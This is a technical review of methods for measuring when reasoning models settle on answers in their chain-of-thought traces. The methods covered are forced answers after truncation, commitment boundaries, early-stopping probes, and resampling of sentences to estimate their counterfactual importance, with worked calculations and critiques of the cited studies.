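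| Share of the trace kept | Originally correct answers that stayed correct |
|---|---|
| 75% | over 90% |
| 50% | about three quarters |
| 25% | nearly half |

Some wrong answers became right, and this happened more often when the trace was shorter. Han and colleagues conclude that the model gathers most of what it needs early, that later steps contribute little, and that excess reasoning sometimes leads it to a wrong answer.

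The numbers support a weaker conclusion. If A is the accuracy with full traces, R the share of correct answers retained and E the share of wrong answers corrected, accuracy after the cut is

A × R + (1 − A) × E

Suppose the model solves 400 of the 500 problems with its full traces, and cutting the traces in half makes it miss about 100 of those. Its accuracy would stay the same only if it now solved all 100 problems it had originally missed. The second half of the trace therefore contributed a lot on this test.

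The corrections may not come from overthinking either. R and E both sort problems by the result of a single run. If the model solves a problem in half of its rollouts, any second attempt will correct some of the wrong answers, and the less of the failed trace remains, the closer the forced answer is to a fresh attempt. An experimenter could test for this by rerunning the failed problems from the start with full-length traces and counting how many the model solves.

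The experiment also did not test the model with 0% of the trace. Nearly half of the correct answers stayed correct when the model had only a quarter of the trace, but it may have been able to give some of them without any of it.

### Cuts the model has rarely met

In training, a reasoning model usually closes its thinking block after reaching a conclusion. A cut closes the block in the middle of a calculation, so a poor answer may result from the unfamiliar situation rather than a lack of information. The cut visibly changed the behaviour of the 7-billion-parameter distillation, which kept reasoning in its answer section.

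Lorup's data suggest how large the effect of an unfamiliar cut might be. At the lengths where extra traces from Qwen3.5-9B ended naturally, they solved 9 to 32 more of 1,276 hard problems (0.7 to 2.5 percentage points) than answers forced from the original traces at the same lengths. Part of this gap probably has another cause, because a trace that ends on its own tends to end when the model has found an answer.

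Two checks help detect whether the suffix is distorting the forced answers. The answer forced at the end of the trace should match the model's natural answer, and the early part of the curve should look similar under two differently worded suffixes. The first check isn't enough because once a trace has stated its answer, the model will repeat it after almost any suffix.

### Work the model was about to do

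In both the addition and base-16 examples, the forced answer differed from the answer the model reaches if it continues, because the model was still partway through its work.

Zhou and colleagues produced this gap deliberately. They took 90 points where a forced answer was correct and inserted a statement that the model had made an error and the answer was some wrong value W. They then compared two readings from the same altered text.

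| Reading after the insertion | Correct | Equal to W |
|---|---|---|
| Answer forced at once | 32.2% | 64.4% |
| Answer after the model continued | 93.6% | 5.0% |

Without the insertion, 94.4% of continuations were correct, so the false claim had almost no lasting effect. A truncation curve would have shown a collapse at that point. The model was small and had already solved each problem before the insertion, so its own working may have made the claim easy to reject.

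On ordinary traces, the same effect appears as short dips, in which the forced answer changes and the earlier answer returns within a few sentences. With Qwen3-4B on numerical questions, *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* counted about 7 changes of forced answer and about 3.4 of these dips per trace. Some of the dips are probably subtotals or the results of half-finished checks. One can test a dip by letting the model continue from the same cut several times.

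### Recall and guessing

A model may score high at an early cut without any help from the reasoning before it, because it remembers the answer or because there are so few options that it often picks the right one by chance. In the same study, the share of traces whose forced answer never changed depended heavily on the type of answer.

| Type of answer | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b (high effort) |
|---|---|---|
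| Choosing a tool from a list | 97% | 87% |
| Writing a search query | 60% | 75% |
| Multiple choice with four options | 51% | 56% |
| A number | 21% | 10% |

The multiple-choice and numerical questions come from different datasets, so guessing isn't the only cause of the gap between them. But a model that guesses at random among four options will match its own final answer 25% of the time. Correcting for this lowers the invented curve's starting value from 40% to (40 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 20%.

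Real models don't guess every option equally often. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated Lanham and colleagues' comparison of answers with and without reasoning on three families of open models. Some small models seemed to ignore their reasoning, but they mostly picked the same letter whatever the question. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options, measured how often a model chose the same letter without reasoning, and divided the original agreement by that rate. A model that always picks B scores 100% on both measures, for a ratio of 1. A model that knows the answers might give the same answer with and without reasoning 90% of the time but choose the same letter only 25% of the time after shuffling, for a ratio of 3.6.

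After this correction, accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in agreement across models and tasks, compared with 2.5% before. Bentham and colleagues doubt that such a measure captures faithfulness at all, and they suggest that larger models may store the content of the reasoning in their weights. That objection applies to claims about how the model reached its answer. A model that recalls its answer is still precommitted, because it doesn't need the trace. But it would be a mistake to credit the first quarter of the trace with information the model had before it began, or to expect the same curve on problems the model hasn't seen.

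High accuracy at 0% of the trace indicates guessing or recall. If accuracy falls when the experimenter shuffles the options or asks for a written answer, guessing was involved. If it falls on problems published after the model's training, recall was involved.

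## Locating the point where the answer stops changing

An average truncation curve doesn't show where each trace switches to its final answer, so Scalena and colleagues looked for the switch in individual traces. They forced the model to answer after every sentence and measured its confidence in the answer it eventually gave. The commitment boundary is their name for the sentence where that confidence jumps the most. They tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Google's gemma-4-26B and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles.

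### How to compute the boundary

1. Force an answer after the complete trace of n sentences, and note its first token.
2. Cut the trace after each sentence i, add the same suffix, and read p_i, the probability the model gives that token. The empty trace gives p₀.
3. Find the largest single-sentence rise, p_i − p_(i−1). The sentence where it occurs is the boundary, i*.
4. Set a threshold halfway between the confidence without reasoning and the confidence after the full trace: τ = p₀ + 0.5 (p_n − p₀).
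5. Label every cut. From the boundary on, forced answers are final guesses. Before it, a forced answer is a middle guess if the model gives it with a likelihood above τ. Otherwise the cut counts as no guess.

Here are invented confidences for the addition trace from the first section. Each of the four options has a letter, so a single token identifies it.

| Sentences kept | Forced answer | Its likelihood | Confidence in 170 | Change | Stage |
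|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 0.45 | 0.10 | | No guess |
| 1 | 160 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.02 | No guess |
| 2 | 160 | 0.90 | 0.04 | −0.04 | Middle guess |
| 3 | 160 | 0.96 | 0.02 | −0.02 | Middle guess |
| 4 | 140 | 0.48 | 0.12 | +0.10 | No guess |
| 5 | 155 | 0.60 | 0.15 | +0.03 | Middle guess |
| 6 | 170 | 0.62 | 0.62 | +0.47 | Final guess |
| 7 | 170 | 0.93 | 0.93 | +0.31 | Final guess |
| 8 | 170 | 0.98 | 0.98 | +0.05 | Final guess |

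The threshold is 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.54. The largest rise, 0.47, puts the boundary at sentence 6, three quarters of the way through. The next rise is two thirds as large, so in this trace the model settles over two sentences. The method also labels 155 a middle guess, although it is only a subtotal on the way to 170.

### Where the boundary falls

In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was a median of 4.6 times the next largest. The boundary came after 43% to 68% of the tokens for that model, depending on the benchmark, and after 13% to 23% for gemma-4-26B. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the boundary's position depends mainly on the model family and less on how hard the task is.

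The boundary's position as a share of the trace depends on both how long the model takes to settle on an answer and how much it writes afterwards. If two models both settle after 500 tokens, and one then writes 250 more tokens while the other writes 2,500, their boundaries fall at 67% and 17%. The gap between gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-26B could therefore come largely from how much they write after settling, so a study should also report the boundary in tokens.

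Difficulty mattered much more in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026). They found that the entropy of the forced answer's tokens dropped sharply after 30% to 34% of the trace on easy problems and 52% to 56% on hard ones. The three models differed by only about four percentage points at either level, but two were Qwen models and the third was a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, so the comparison could hardly reveal differences between model families. Scalena and colleagues had removed questions that a model answered correctly without reasoning, which probably excluded many of the easy ones.

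### Middle guesses

Before the boundary, the models often gave a different answer with moderate confidence (a likelihood of about 0.69) and later revised it. These intermediate answers tended to recur across rollouts of the same question, with a median overlap of 0.71, where 1 is complete overlap.

Traces with middle guesses were more than twice as long as traces without them. On MATH-500, the median gpt-oss-20b trace had 428 tokens with no middle guess, 609 with one and 904 with two or more. On ZebraLogic, the median rose from 1,126 tokens with one middle guess to 7,034 with four. On AIME 2025, the relationship between middle guesses and trace length was not statistically significant.

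Longer traces would tend to have more middle guesses even if those guesses were accidents of where the cut fell, because every extra sentence adds another forced answer and so another chance to record one. Harder questions could also lead to both longer traces and more middle guesses, as they could with backtracking. The link between length and middle guesses therefore doesn't establish that a middle guess is a hypothesis the model believed and then gave up, or that abandoning hypotheses takes a lot of text.

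The recurrence of guesses across rollouts also has two possible explanations. The model may tend toward the same wrong answer every time, as in Althoubi's experiment on repeated errors. Or the guesses may be subtotals, which recur because most runs solve the problem in the same way. Gemma-4-26B's traces on AIME contain clear cases of subtotals. On one problem it reached the final answer as 21 + 56 − 7 = 70, and when forced to answer partway through, it gave 21.

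*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) provides some evidence on how many such guesses are real beliefs. In one run of a 7-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, they collected all 134 cases in which several forced answers in a row agreed on a wrong value, and two annotators labelled each case. The model had settled on the wrong value in only 24.6% of cases. In 56.7% it had not converged on any answer, and in the remaining 18.7% the agreement came from the format of the forced answer. The cases didn't have to be high-confidence, so the share of real beliefs among Scalena and colleagues' middle guesses may be higher.

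The wording of the suffix matters most early in the trace. When Mo and colleagues forced answers from the same cut traces with two different suffixes, the answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the trace and 16% of the time in the final third. Experimenters studying middle guesses should keep only those that appear under both wordings.

### Whether there is a boundary at all

The method returns a boundary for every trace, even one in which confidence drifts upwards with no clear switch, because every series of numbers has a largest rise. The important result is therefore how much bigger the largest rise is than the next largest. If the total change, p_n − p₀, were spread evenly across the steps, the two would be equal. If the rises were 50 random draws from a normal distribution, the largest would be roughly 1.2 times as big as the next. The median ratio of 4.6 is far above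 both, although half of the traces have a lower ratio.

A high ratio doesn't prove that one sentence settled the matter, because converting scores to probabilities exaggerates jumps. If each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the final answer by about 20, the probability might go from 0.01 to 0.18, 0.82 and 0.99. The middle rise is 3.7 times as big as the ones on either side, even though all three sentences had the same effect on the odds. Plotting the logarithm of the odds would distinguish a steady build-up from a real jump. Either way, the model settles within a few sentences, which is quick in a trace of a hundred or more.

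The average plots in both papers make the change look sharper than the individual traces justify. Scalena and colleagues rescale each trace so that its boundary falls at the same place, and Xu and colleagues align theirs at the steepest drop in entropy. Each trace then contributes its own largest step at that position, so the average would show a sharp change there even if the series were noise. The plateau that follows is better evidence. In Scalena and colleagues' plots, confidence in the final answer stays high from the boundary to the end, whereas a chance spike would fall back within a few sentences.

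Other methods can return no boundary. Bigelow and colleagues fit one statistical model with no change point and one with at least one, and compare how well they explain the series. On one trivia question, the answer distribution stayed mostly on the right actress until token 34 and then collapsed onto a wrong one. Xu and colleagues use a running total called CUSUM, where H_i is the entropy of the forced answer at step i:

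S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + log(f₁(H_i) / f₀(H_i)))

Here f₁ describes how likely each entropy value is after the model has settled, and f₀ describes how likely it is before. A reading typical of a settled model raises the total, and any other reading lowers it, but never below zero. The method declares a boundary once the total reaches a chosen level h. If h is 4 and five readings contribute 2, −3, 2, 2 and 2, the total runs 2, 0, 2, 4, and the method declares a boundary at the fourth reading. A trace whose total never reaches h has no boundary. The formula also works while the model is still writing, whereas finding the largest rise requires the finished trace.

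### The traces that were left out

Scalena and colleagues dropped traces that were already right without reasoning and those in which the full trace hardly raised the model's confidence. Their filter for shared first tokens also removed 57% of gemma-4-26B's traces on AIME 2025.

Their check for shared first tokens started with 7,883 MATH-500 traces from gpt-oss-20b, and their analysis of trace length covers 4,366. Shared first tokens account for about 855 of the missing traces. They presumably excluded most of the other 2,700 or so, about a third of the original traces, because the model was already right or gained too little confidence.

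Those are the traces most likely to have had a settled answer from the start. They include traces where the model could give the correct answer immediately and traces where it held a wrong answer throughout. If 45% of traces settled at 0% and the rest settled halfway through on average, the average boundary over all traces would be at 27.5%. The published positions therefore hold only for traces that change the answer. Measuring how often the answer changes requires keeping all traces and reporting the share whose forced answer never differs from the final one.

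### Stability after the boundary

Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. They cite the plateau in confidence and the finding that sentences opening with words such as "wait", "but" or "check" are about as common after the boundary as before it. For example, about 12% of Qwen3-14B's sentences begin with "but" on either side. A model can therefore keep sounding doubtful after its forced answer has stopped changing, which is another reason not to count cue words as revisions.

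But the answer is stable after the boundary partly because the boundary is defined as the jump towards the answer the trace ended with. If a late check had overturned that answer, the boundary would have been at that check, and the earlier answer would count as a middle guess. The text after the boundary therefore contains mostly checks that confirmed the answer, which doesn't mean the model could do without checking.

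Letting the model continue afresh from a point chosen without knowing how the trace ends avoids this problem. Zhou and colleagues took the first correct forced answer in each of 379 traces by a 1.5-billion-parameter model and let the model continue four times from there. All four continuations kept the correct answer at 348 of the points, and accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. Most losses came from a few problems. At the 12 points where the original trace ended with a wrong answer, 47.9% of the continuations kept the right answer, compared with 98.0% at the other points.

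Correct answers are thus quite stable once the model can give them, but in a live trace nobody knows whether the current answer is correct, and one that looks settled halfway through may still change. Mo and colleagues followed 1,500 MATH-500 traces by the 7-billion-parameter distillation. In 736 of them, the model gave the same forced answer at least three times in a row and later abandoned it, and 84.2% of those traces still ended with the correct answer. In one trace, it gave 37 ten times in a row before finding the correct answer, 46.

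### Forced answers that lag behind the run

As the addition trace showed, a forced answer can differ from the one the run eventually gives, so the forced answer may stop changing well after the final answer is predictable.

In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) measured this difference on MATH-500 with nearly the same suffix as Scalena and colleagues. They cut Qwen3-32B's traces after 10% of the tokens. At least six of eight free continuations were correct on 70% of the problems, while the forced answer was correct on only 34%. One problem asked for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50. All eight continuations from the 10% cut reached −50, but the forced answer was 50 at cuts up to 80% of the trace. A boundary computed from forced answers would have come very late in that trace.

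Wang and Zhu's continuations don't establish their conclusion that the model knows the answer before it can say it, because the model can work the problem out while continuing. Qwen3-32B solved 82% of these problems when run from the start, so continuations from the first cut, at 10%, would do well even if the text before the cut contributed nothing. Without continuations from the prompt alone, we can't tell what that text added.

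Two other studies use a stricter test than the largest rise, looking for the point after which the forced answer stays the same at every later reading. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) found that this point was most often near the start for trivia questions and around 80% of the way through on MATH-500. In *Settle* (2026), where the forced answer also had to be correct, 84% to 88% of MATH-500 traces settled early, with median settling points 19% to 32% of the way through the trace.

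| Rule for when the answer has settled | Study | Models and questions | Position in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest rise in confidence | Scalena and colleagues | gemma-4-26B, four benchmarks | 13–23% |
| Largest rise in confidence | Scalena and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, four benchmarks | 43–68% |
| Sharp fall in entropy | Xu and colleagues | Three Qwen-based models, mixed tasks | 30–34% (easy), 52–56% (hard) |
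| Every later forced answer correct | *Settle* | Qwen3 and Nemotron models, MATH-500 | Median 19–32% of traces that settled |
| Forced answer no longer changes | *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* | MATH-500 | Most often about 80% |
| At least six of eight continuations correct | Wang and Zhu | Qwen3-32B, MATH-500 | 25% on average |

The two stability rules give very different positions on the same test set, but they were applied to different models, and one position is a median over the traces that settled while the other is the peak of a distribution. A stability rule restarts at every brief dip in the forced answer, so taking readings more often catches more dips and pushes the boundary later. A comparison between two models needs the same rule and the same spacing of readings for both.

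### Altering the numbers before and after the boundary

Scalena and colleagues also tested the boundary by changing numbers in the trace. The final answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they altered 20% of the numbers after it. They take this as evidence that only the part before the boundary shapes the answer.

The two conditions differ in more than the position of the errors. In the earlier condition, the model answers right after the altered text, without the rest of the trace. In the later condition, it has the whole trace, including an unaltered first part that has already reached the answer. A model that has just reached its boundary may also have written the answer only once. If the alteration changes that number 20% of the time and the model copies whatever it finds there, copying alone would account for about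 20 of the 39 points lost. After the boundary, most traces repeat the answer several times, so several correct copies usually remain.

Copying can have a very large effect in experiments of this kind. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model worked solutions to school mathematics problems and corrupted the last third of each one. Accuracy fell by 76 points. When Garcia deleted only the line stating the final answer, the same corruption lowered accuracy by just 4 points. When a correct solution ended with a wrong answer line, the smaller models usually gave the wrong answer, but a 32-billion-parameter model almost never did. Scalena and colleagues' models lie between these sizes, so copying may have affected them less.

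Forcing the answer immediately also measures the damage before the model has a chance to recover. When Zhou and colleagues planted a false claim, most forced answers followed it, while most continuations recovered. Scalena and colleagues' models might likewise have corrected many of the altered numbers if they had been allowed to continue.

The 95% figure is the stronger half of the result. In gemma-4-26B's traces, the part after the boundary is three to seven times as long as the part before it, so the same 20% would alter several times as many numbers. A fairer comparison would remove the stated answers from both parts, alter equally many numbers in each, and let the model continue from each.

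### Stopping at the boundary

If the text after the boundary doesn't affect the answer, a system could save tokens by stopping there. It would have to recognise the boundary while the model is still writing, with no final answer to compare against. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to do this. After every sentence, the probe takes the model's activations over the last few sentences and classifies the current state as no guess, middle guess or final guess. When it predicts a final guess twice in a row, the system ends the trace and makes the model answer.

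The probe was trained on MATH-500 traces and tested on other problems from the same set. For gpt-oss-20b, it fired before the true boundary in 6.9% of traces and saved about 35% of the tokens. For the other two models, it fired early in about 5% of traces and saved about 66% of the tokens.

Requiring more consecutive predictions before stopping saves fewer tokens but preserves more accuracy. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b scored 80% with its full traces. Stopping after one prediction saved 39% of the tokens and gave an accuracy of about 71% (89% of the full-trace score). Waiting for five in a row saved 26% and gave about 78% (98% of the full-trace score). Cutting every trace at the same share of its length gave lower accuracy for the same savings, as low as 57%.

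Results varied on the other benchmarks, which were not in the probe's training data. The probe saved 25% of the tokens on AIME 2025 and 35% on GPQA-Diamond with a small loss of accuracy. On ZebraLogic it saved only 6%, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. This weaker result probably reflects the many confident intermediate guesses on these puzzles, which a probe can misclassify as final ones.

Scalena and colleagues didn't compare their probe with established methods for stopping early. Mo and colleagues replayed 3,520 versions of a simpler rule, which stops when recent forced answers agree. None met the standards they had set beforehand for both safety and savings. At a saving of 28%, the best version lowered accuracy by 6 points, compared with 0.5 points for DEER, which measures the model's confidence in a trial answer at natural breaks in the reasoning. In 10.6% of cases, even a version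 that waited for 12 matching answers stopped on an answer that would later have changed. In 155 of those 216 cases, stopping early turned a right final answer into a wrong one, and it did the opposite in only 16. DEER and the probe both rely on a measure of confidence, which may be why they lose less accuracy, though the two studies used different models.

The probe was trained only on traces in which the model was wrong at the start and changed its answer later, so its training data has no examples of an answer that was settled before the first sentence. On ordinary questions, stopping early saves the most computation when the answer is settled from the start, but the published tests don't show whether the probe would detect such cases.

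## Resampling the rest of a trace to measure what one sentence changes

Unlike forcing an immediate answer, letting the model continue can show what answer it was likely to reach. To measure the effect of one sentence, an experimenter can resample the rest of the trace from just before the sentence and again from just after it. The difference between the two answer distributions shows how much that sentence changed the outcome.

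Forcing the model to answer partway through a trace is a poor way to measure the effect of a single sentence, because a step that the answer depends on may come late in every run. Suppose a geometry problem needs a formula that the model reliably derives around sentence 80. Answers forced before then are all wrong, so none of the earlier sentences seems to matter, not even the one in which the model chose the method that leads to the formula. Forcing answers also attributes a result to the calculation that produces it rather than to the decision to do that calculation. For these reasons, Bogdan and colleagues let the model continue reasoning instead.

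### From tokens to sentences

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow and colleagues resampled at every token of a response. They started with one greedy response from GPT-3.5. At each position they took every token to which the model gave a probability of at least 5%, put it in that position, and sampled 30 continuations. The answer distribution at position t is then an average over those tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

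o_t(a) = Σ_w p(w) × (share of continuations after token w that end in answer a)

On one physics question, GPT-3.5 wrote an equation that evaluates to 8.9 m/s², the correct option. For the first digit of the value, the token "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%, so the greedy response gave 9.8 m/s², another of the options. The distribution of final answers had been roughly stable until that digit, where it collapsed onto the wrong answer.

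The most likely answer sometimes changed at odd places. On a word problem about electricity use, it depended on whether the model next wrote an opening bracket or the word "by". Bigelow and colleagues analysed 30 questions from each of seven tasks. The share of responses with at least one sudden change ranged from 0% on a coin-flipping task to 63% on a task of joining the last letters of names. It was 27% to 43% on mathematics and question answering.

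An answer can also remain undecided without any sudden change. On the coin-flipping task, a response had on average only a 20% chance of containing no token that would greatly shift the answer distribution. Small risks at each token add up to this. If each of 150 tokens has a 1% chance of causing such a shift, a response avoids all of them 22% of the time.

The method used about a million tokens for each of GPT-3.5's short responses. For an average trace in *Thought Anchors*, drawing 100 continuations at every token would take almost 900 million tokens, even without trying alternatives at each position. Bogdan and colleagues resampled at each sentence instead of at every token. Sentences in these traces average 29 tokens, but they chose them mainly because a sentence, unlike a token, usually holds one complete step.

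### Comparing runs with and without a sentence

To score sentence i, the procedure is as follows:

1. Sample a complete trace and split it into sentences.
2. Keep everything up to and including sentence i, sample 100 rollouts, and count the final answers.
3. Keep everything up to just before sentence i and sample 100 rollouts. In each one, the model writes a new sentence in place of sentence i and then the rest of the trace.
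4. Drop the rollouts from step 3 whose new sentence means nearly the same as the original.
5. Measure how far apart the two answer distributions are.

The rollouts that start after sentence 12 serve both as runs that keep sentence 12 and as runs that resample sentence 13, so a whole trace needs only one set of 100 rollouts per sentence.

For step 4, Bogdan and colleagues used a small embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of 384 numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. They counted a replacement as different if its similarity to the original was below 0.8. This was the median over all pairs of an original and its replacement, so about half of all replacements counted as different.

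For step 5, they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Write p(a) for the share of answer a in rollouts that contain the sentence, and p′(a) for its share in rollouts where a sentence of different meaning took its place. The counterfactual importance of the sentence is

importance = Σ_a p′(a) ln( p′(a) / p(a) )

Suppose 80% of rollouts are correct with the sentence and 30% without it, and all the wrong ones give the same answer. Then

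importance = 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.2) = −0.29 + 0.88 = 0.58 nats

Nats are the unit you get from using natural logarithms, and 0.58 nats is 0.84 bits. If the two distributions are identical, the importance is 0.

The filter makes a large difference to this number. Suppose half the replacement sentences mean much the same as the original, and 80% of their rollouts are correct too. Averaging these with the 30% for the other half gives 55% correct overall. Comparing 55/45 with 80/20 gives 0.16 nats, about a quarter of the filtered value. Bogdan and colleagues call this unfiltered version resampling importance.

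The unfiltered score is useful for finding when the outcome was decided. If the model almost always writes the same thing at some point, earlier text has already determined that sentence, so its unfiltered score will be near zero however much the answer depends on it. The filtered score measures whether the content of the sentence matters, but it can be based on very few rollouts. Bogdan and colleagues warn that it becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements differ in meaning.

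### Pitfalls in the score

The divergence doesn't show whether a sentence raises or lowers accuracy. A sentence that lowers accuracy from 80% to 30% scores 0.53, almost as much as one that raises it from 30% to 80%. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) instead use a signed measure, the change in the probability that the run ends in a chosen answer. They call it the step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning. This measure is easier to interpret, but it ignores shifts among the other answers.

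The divergence is also infinite if an answer occurs without the sentence but never with it. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to every count, but the choice of constant can change the score substantially. Suppose a sentence raises the share of correct rollouts from 50% to 100 out of 100. Adding 0.5 to each count gives 2.0 nats, while adding 0.01 gives 3.9. This affects the most decisive sentences, so a study should report its constant.

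Sampling noise gives even an irrelevant sentence a positive score. Two sets of 100 rollouts from the same two-answer distribution differ by about 0.01 nats on average, or by over 0.05 if only ten replacements pass the filter.

A more serious problem is that the filter may miss a changed number, because it compares wording and topic. An embedding model may well rate "47 + 38 = 75" and "47 + 38 = 85" as almost the same sentence. If so, step 4 drops the rollouts in which the model made or avoided the arithmetic error, and a calculation that decided the answer gets a low score. An experimenter can check for this by treating any replacement with different numbers as different in meaning.

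### Which sentences change the answer most

Bogdan and colleagues ran a 14-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 ten times on each of 1,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset to find their ten problems with mixed outcomes. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each of the ten. GPT-4o sorted the sentences by function. About a third were calculations, a fifth recalled facts, 15.5% stated a plan, and 14% expressed uncertainty, a category that includes backtracking.

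They scored every sentence in two ways. The forced-answer score is the divergence between 100 answers forced before the sentence and 100 forced after it, and calculations scored highest on it. The second score was counterfactual importance, on which planning and uncertainty sentences scored higher than calculations and recalled facts. A Llama-based distilled model with 8 billion parameters gave the same ordering on the same ten problems.

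Chance differences probably don't explain the high scores for planning and uncertainty. Calculations have fewer replacements with a different meaning, so chance should inflate their scores more. The number-blind filter would instead lower calculation scores relative to planning and uncertainty, which could account for part of the gap.

Results from Du and colleagues make that suspicion more plausible. They sampled 50 rollouts per step without filtering them by meaning, and called a step consequential if it very probably changed the chance of reaching the trace's own final answer by more than 10 percentage points. In correct responses from the reasoning model Qwen3-1.7B, uncertainty sentences were again among the most often consequential, but so were calculations. In incorrect responses, the statement of the final answer was most often consequential, whereas in *Thought Anchors* it had the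 lowest counterfactual importance of any sentence type. The studies differ in other ways too, as Du and colleagues used a much smaller model and more varied problems, and split traces into steps at blank lines.

A sentence's function is a weak guide to its effect. In one geometry trace, Du and colleagues found two self-checks that both began with "Alternatively, maybe". The first proposed checking the problem setup again and didn't change the chance of the final answer, while the other questioned the coordinates of point A, uncovered a sign error and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

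Judge models can't replace resampling yet. Du and colleagues had language models pick out the consequential steps in traces. Capable judges did better than a baseline that used only how common such steps are, but fell well short of the best score possible given the noise in the estimates. A model trained for the task came close to that limit on incorrect responses but stayed far below it on correct ones.

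### The turn in the base-16 example

The first section described one turn in a trace about how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19 rather than 20 because the leading 6 is 0110 in binary and its first zero doesn't count. The fuller trace is as follows.

| Sentences | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| 2–8 | Each base-16 digit is four binary digits, so five of them make 20 |
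| 9–12 | Asks whether that always holds, repeats 20, and wonders about a leading zero |
| 13 | Proposes to work out the decimal value and count its binary digits |
| 15–33 | Converts the number to 419,430 |
| 34–41 | Places it between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, which gives 19 |
| 42–63 | Notices the conflict with 20, repeats the conversion and gets 19 again |
| 64–73 | Suggests that leading zeros explain the difference, with some wavering |

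Resampled accuracy fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumped at sentence 13, which had the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. Sentence 12 is the first to name the actual problem, the leading zero, but the model was no closer to a correct answer after writing it. The outcome changed when the model proposed another method in sentence 13, without explaining why 20 was wrong.

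Forced answers don't show this turn because sentence 13 contains no result yet. They would probably change only around sentence 41, where 19 first appears. A reader of the truncation curve would then conclude that the arithmetic decided the answer, when the arithmetic probably followed from a choice the model made 28 sentences earlier.

Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote at this point in other rollouts. Two led to correct answers and three to wrong ones. One successful rollout began by converting the number to decimal, as the original did, and the other just proposed to convert it "step by step". One failed rollout began with "Let me think about the conversion process", and another wrote the first digit as 0110, with its leading zero. Each sentence was followed by only one run, so chance may have decided some of the outcomes, but a reader could hardly have guessed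 them from the sentences.

The example also shows that an answer can remain uncertain long after the model first states it. The model reached the correct answer, 19, at sentence 41, but the rollouts were all correct only when they started from points after sentence 73. Between those sentences, the model reconsidered 20 several times. This rechecking seems to have removed a small remaining chance of error.

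### Effects on later sentences

The same rollouts can show how one sentence affects another. Bogdan and colleagues compare how often some later sentence F appears, in the same or similar words, with and without sentence i:

importance(i → F) = P(F appears, given sentence i) − P(F appears, given a different sentence in place of i)

A positive value means that sentence i makes F more likely. They applied this to a trace in which the model had to find how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. The model computed a difference of 89 and then wrote that this seemed large. That remark raised the chance of several later rechecks by 25 to 32 points. One of those rechecks, a proposal to check the hundreds place for 4s again, raised the chance of the next checking step by 43 points and the chance of the final answer statement by 41.

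The model's answer was still wrong. It had counted 48 numbers with a 4 in the units place, when there are 49, and the late check covered the hundreds place, where its count of 89 was correct. The scores show that the doubt led to more checking, but one has to read the trace to find out whether the checking addressed the error.

Bogdan and colleagues also tried measures based on attention, which lets a model draw on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Attention runs through many parallel components called heads, some of which concentrate on a few earlier sentences. The sentences that receive this attention tend to have larger effects on later text when resampled, with an average rank correlation of 0.22. For a second measure, they blocked all attention to a sentence and recorded how the model's probabilities for later tokens changed. These changes correlated with the sentence-to-sentence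 scores at 0.20 on average, and at 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

The correlations were positive in 18 and 19 of the 20 traces, so the measures are related. But a correlation of 0.2 is far too low for attention to stand in for resampling, and it concerns effects on later sentences, not on the final answer. The measures were unlikely to agree perfectly, because blocking attention isolates the direct link between two sentences, while resampling also counts every indirect effect through the text in between. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) likewise describes resampling as less local than masking sentences, and as compute-intensive.

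### Telling real changes from noise

Testing every sentence separately will flag many that had no effect. With 50 rollouts from just before a sentence and 50 from just after, and an answer that appears in about half of them, the difference in how often it appears has a standard error of 10 percentage points. In a trace of 500 sentences, testing each at the usual 5% level flags about 25 by chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes most of these false positives but also hides real effects, and Du and colleagues note that this problem grows with the length of the trace.

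Their alternative uses the order of the steps. If the estimated chance of the final answer is 50% at ten successive steps and about 90% at the next ten, the 20 estimates together are strong evidence of a change, even if each is noisy. An algorithm divides the series into flat stretches, with a penalty for each extra stretch to keep it from treating noise as change. Du and colleagues set the penalty so that the algorithm finds a change in 2% of series that have none.

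The 10-point threshold can miss gradual changes. A run can move from 20% to 70% in ten steps of 5 points, none of which counts as consequential. Such runs seem to be common in reasoning models. Among the incorrect responses by Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode on, 59% approached their wrong answer gradually, and a single step accounted for at least half the rise in only 24%. Sudden rises were more common with the reasoning mode off.

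In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) resampled 1,000 continuations per token instead of 20 or 30. The answer distribution on their example question became smooth almost everywhere, apart from a few sharp changes. The error shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, as expected if the jitter is pure sampling noise. Much of the small-scale movement that made the model's likely answer seem to shift chaotically from token to token in the 2024 paper was noise from using only 30 samples.

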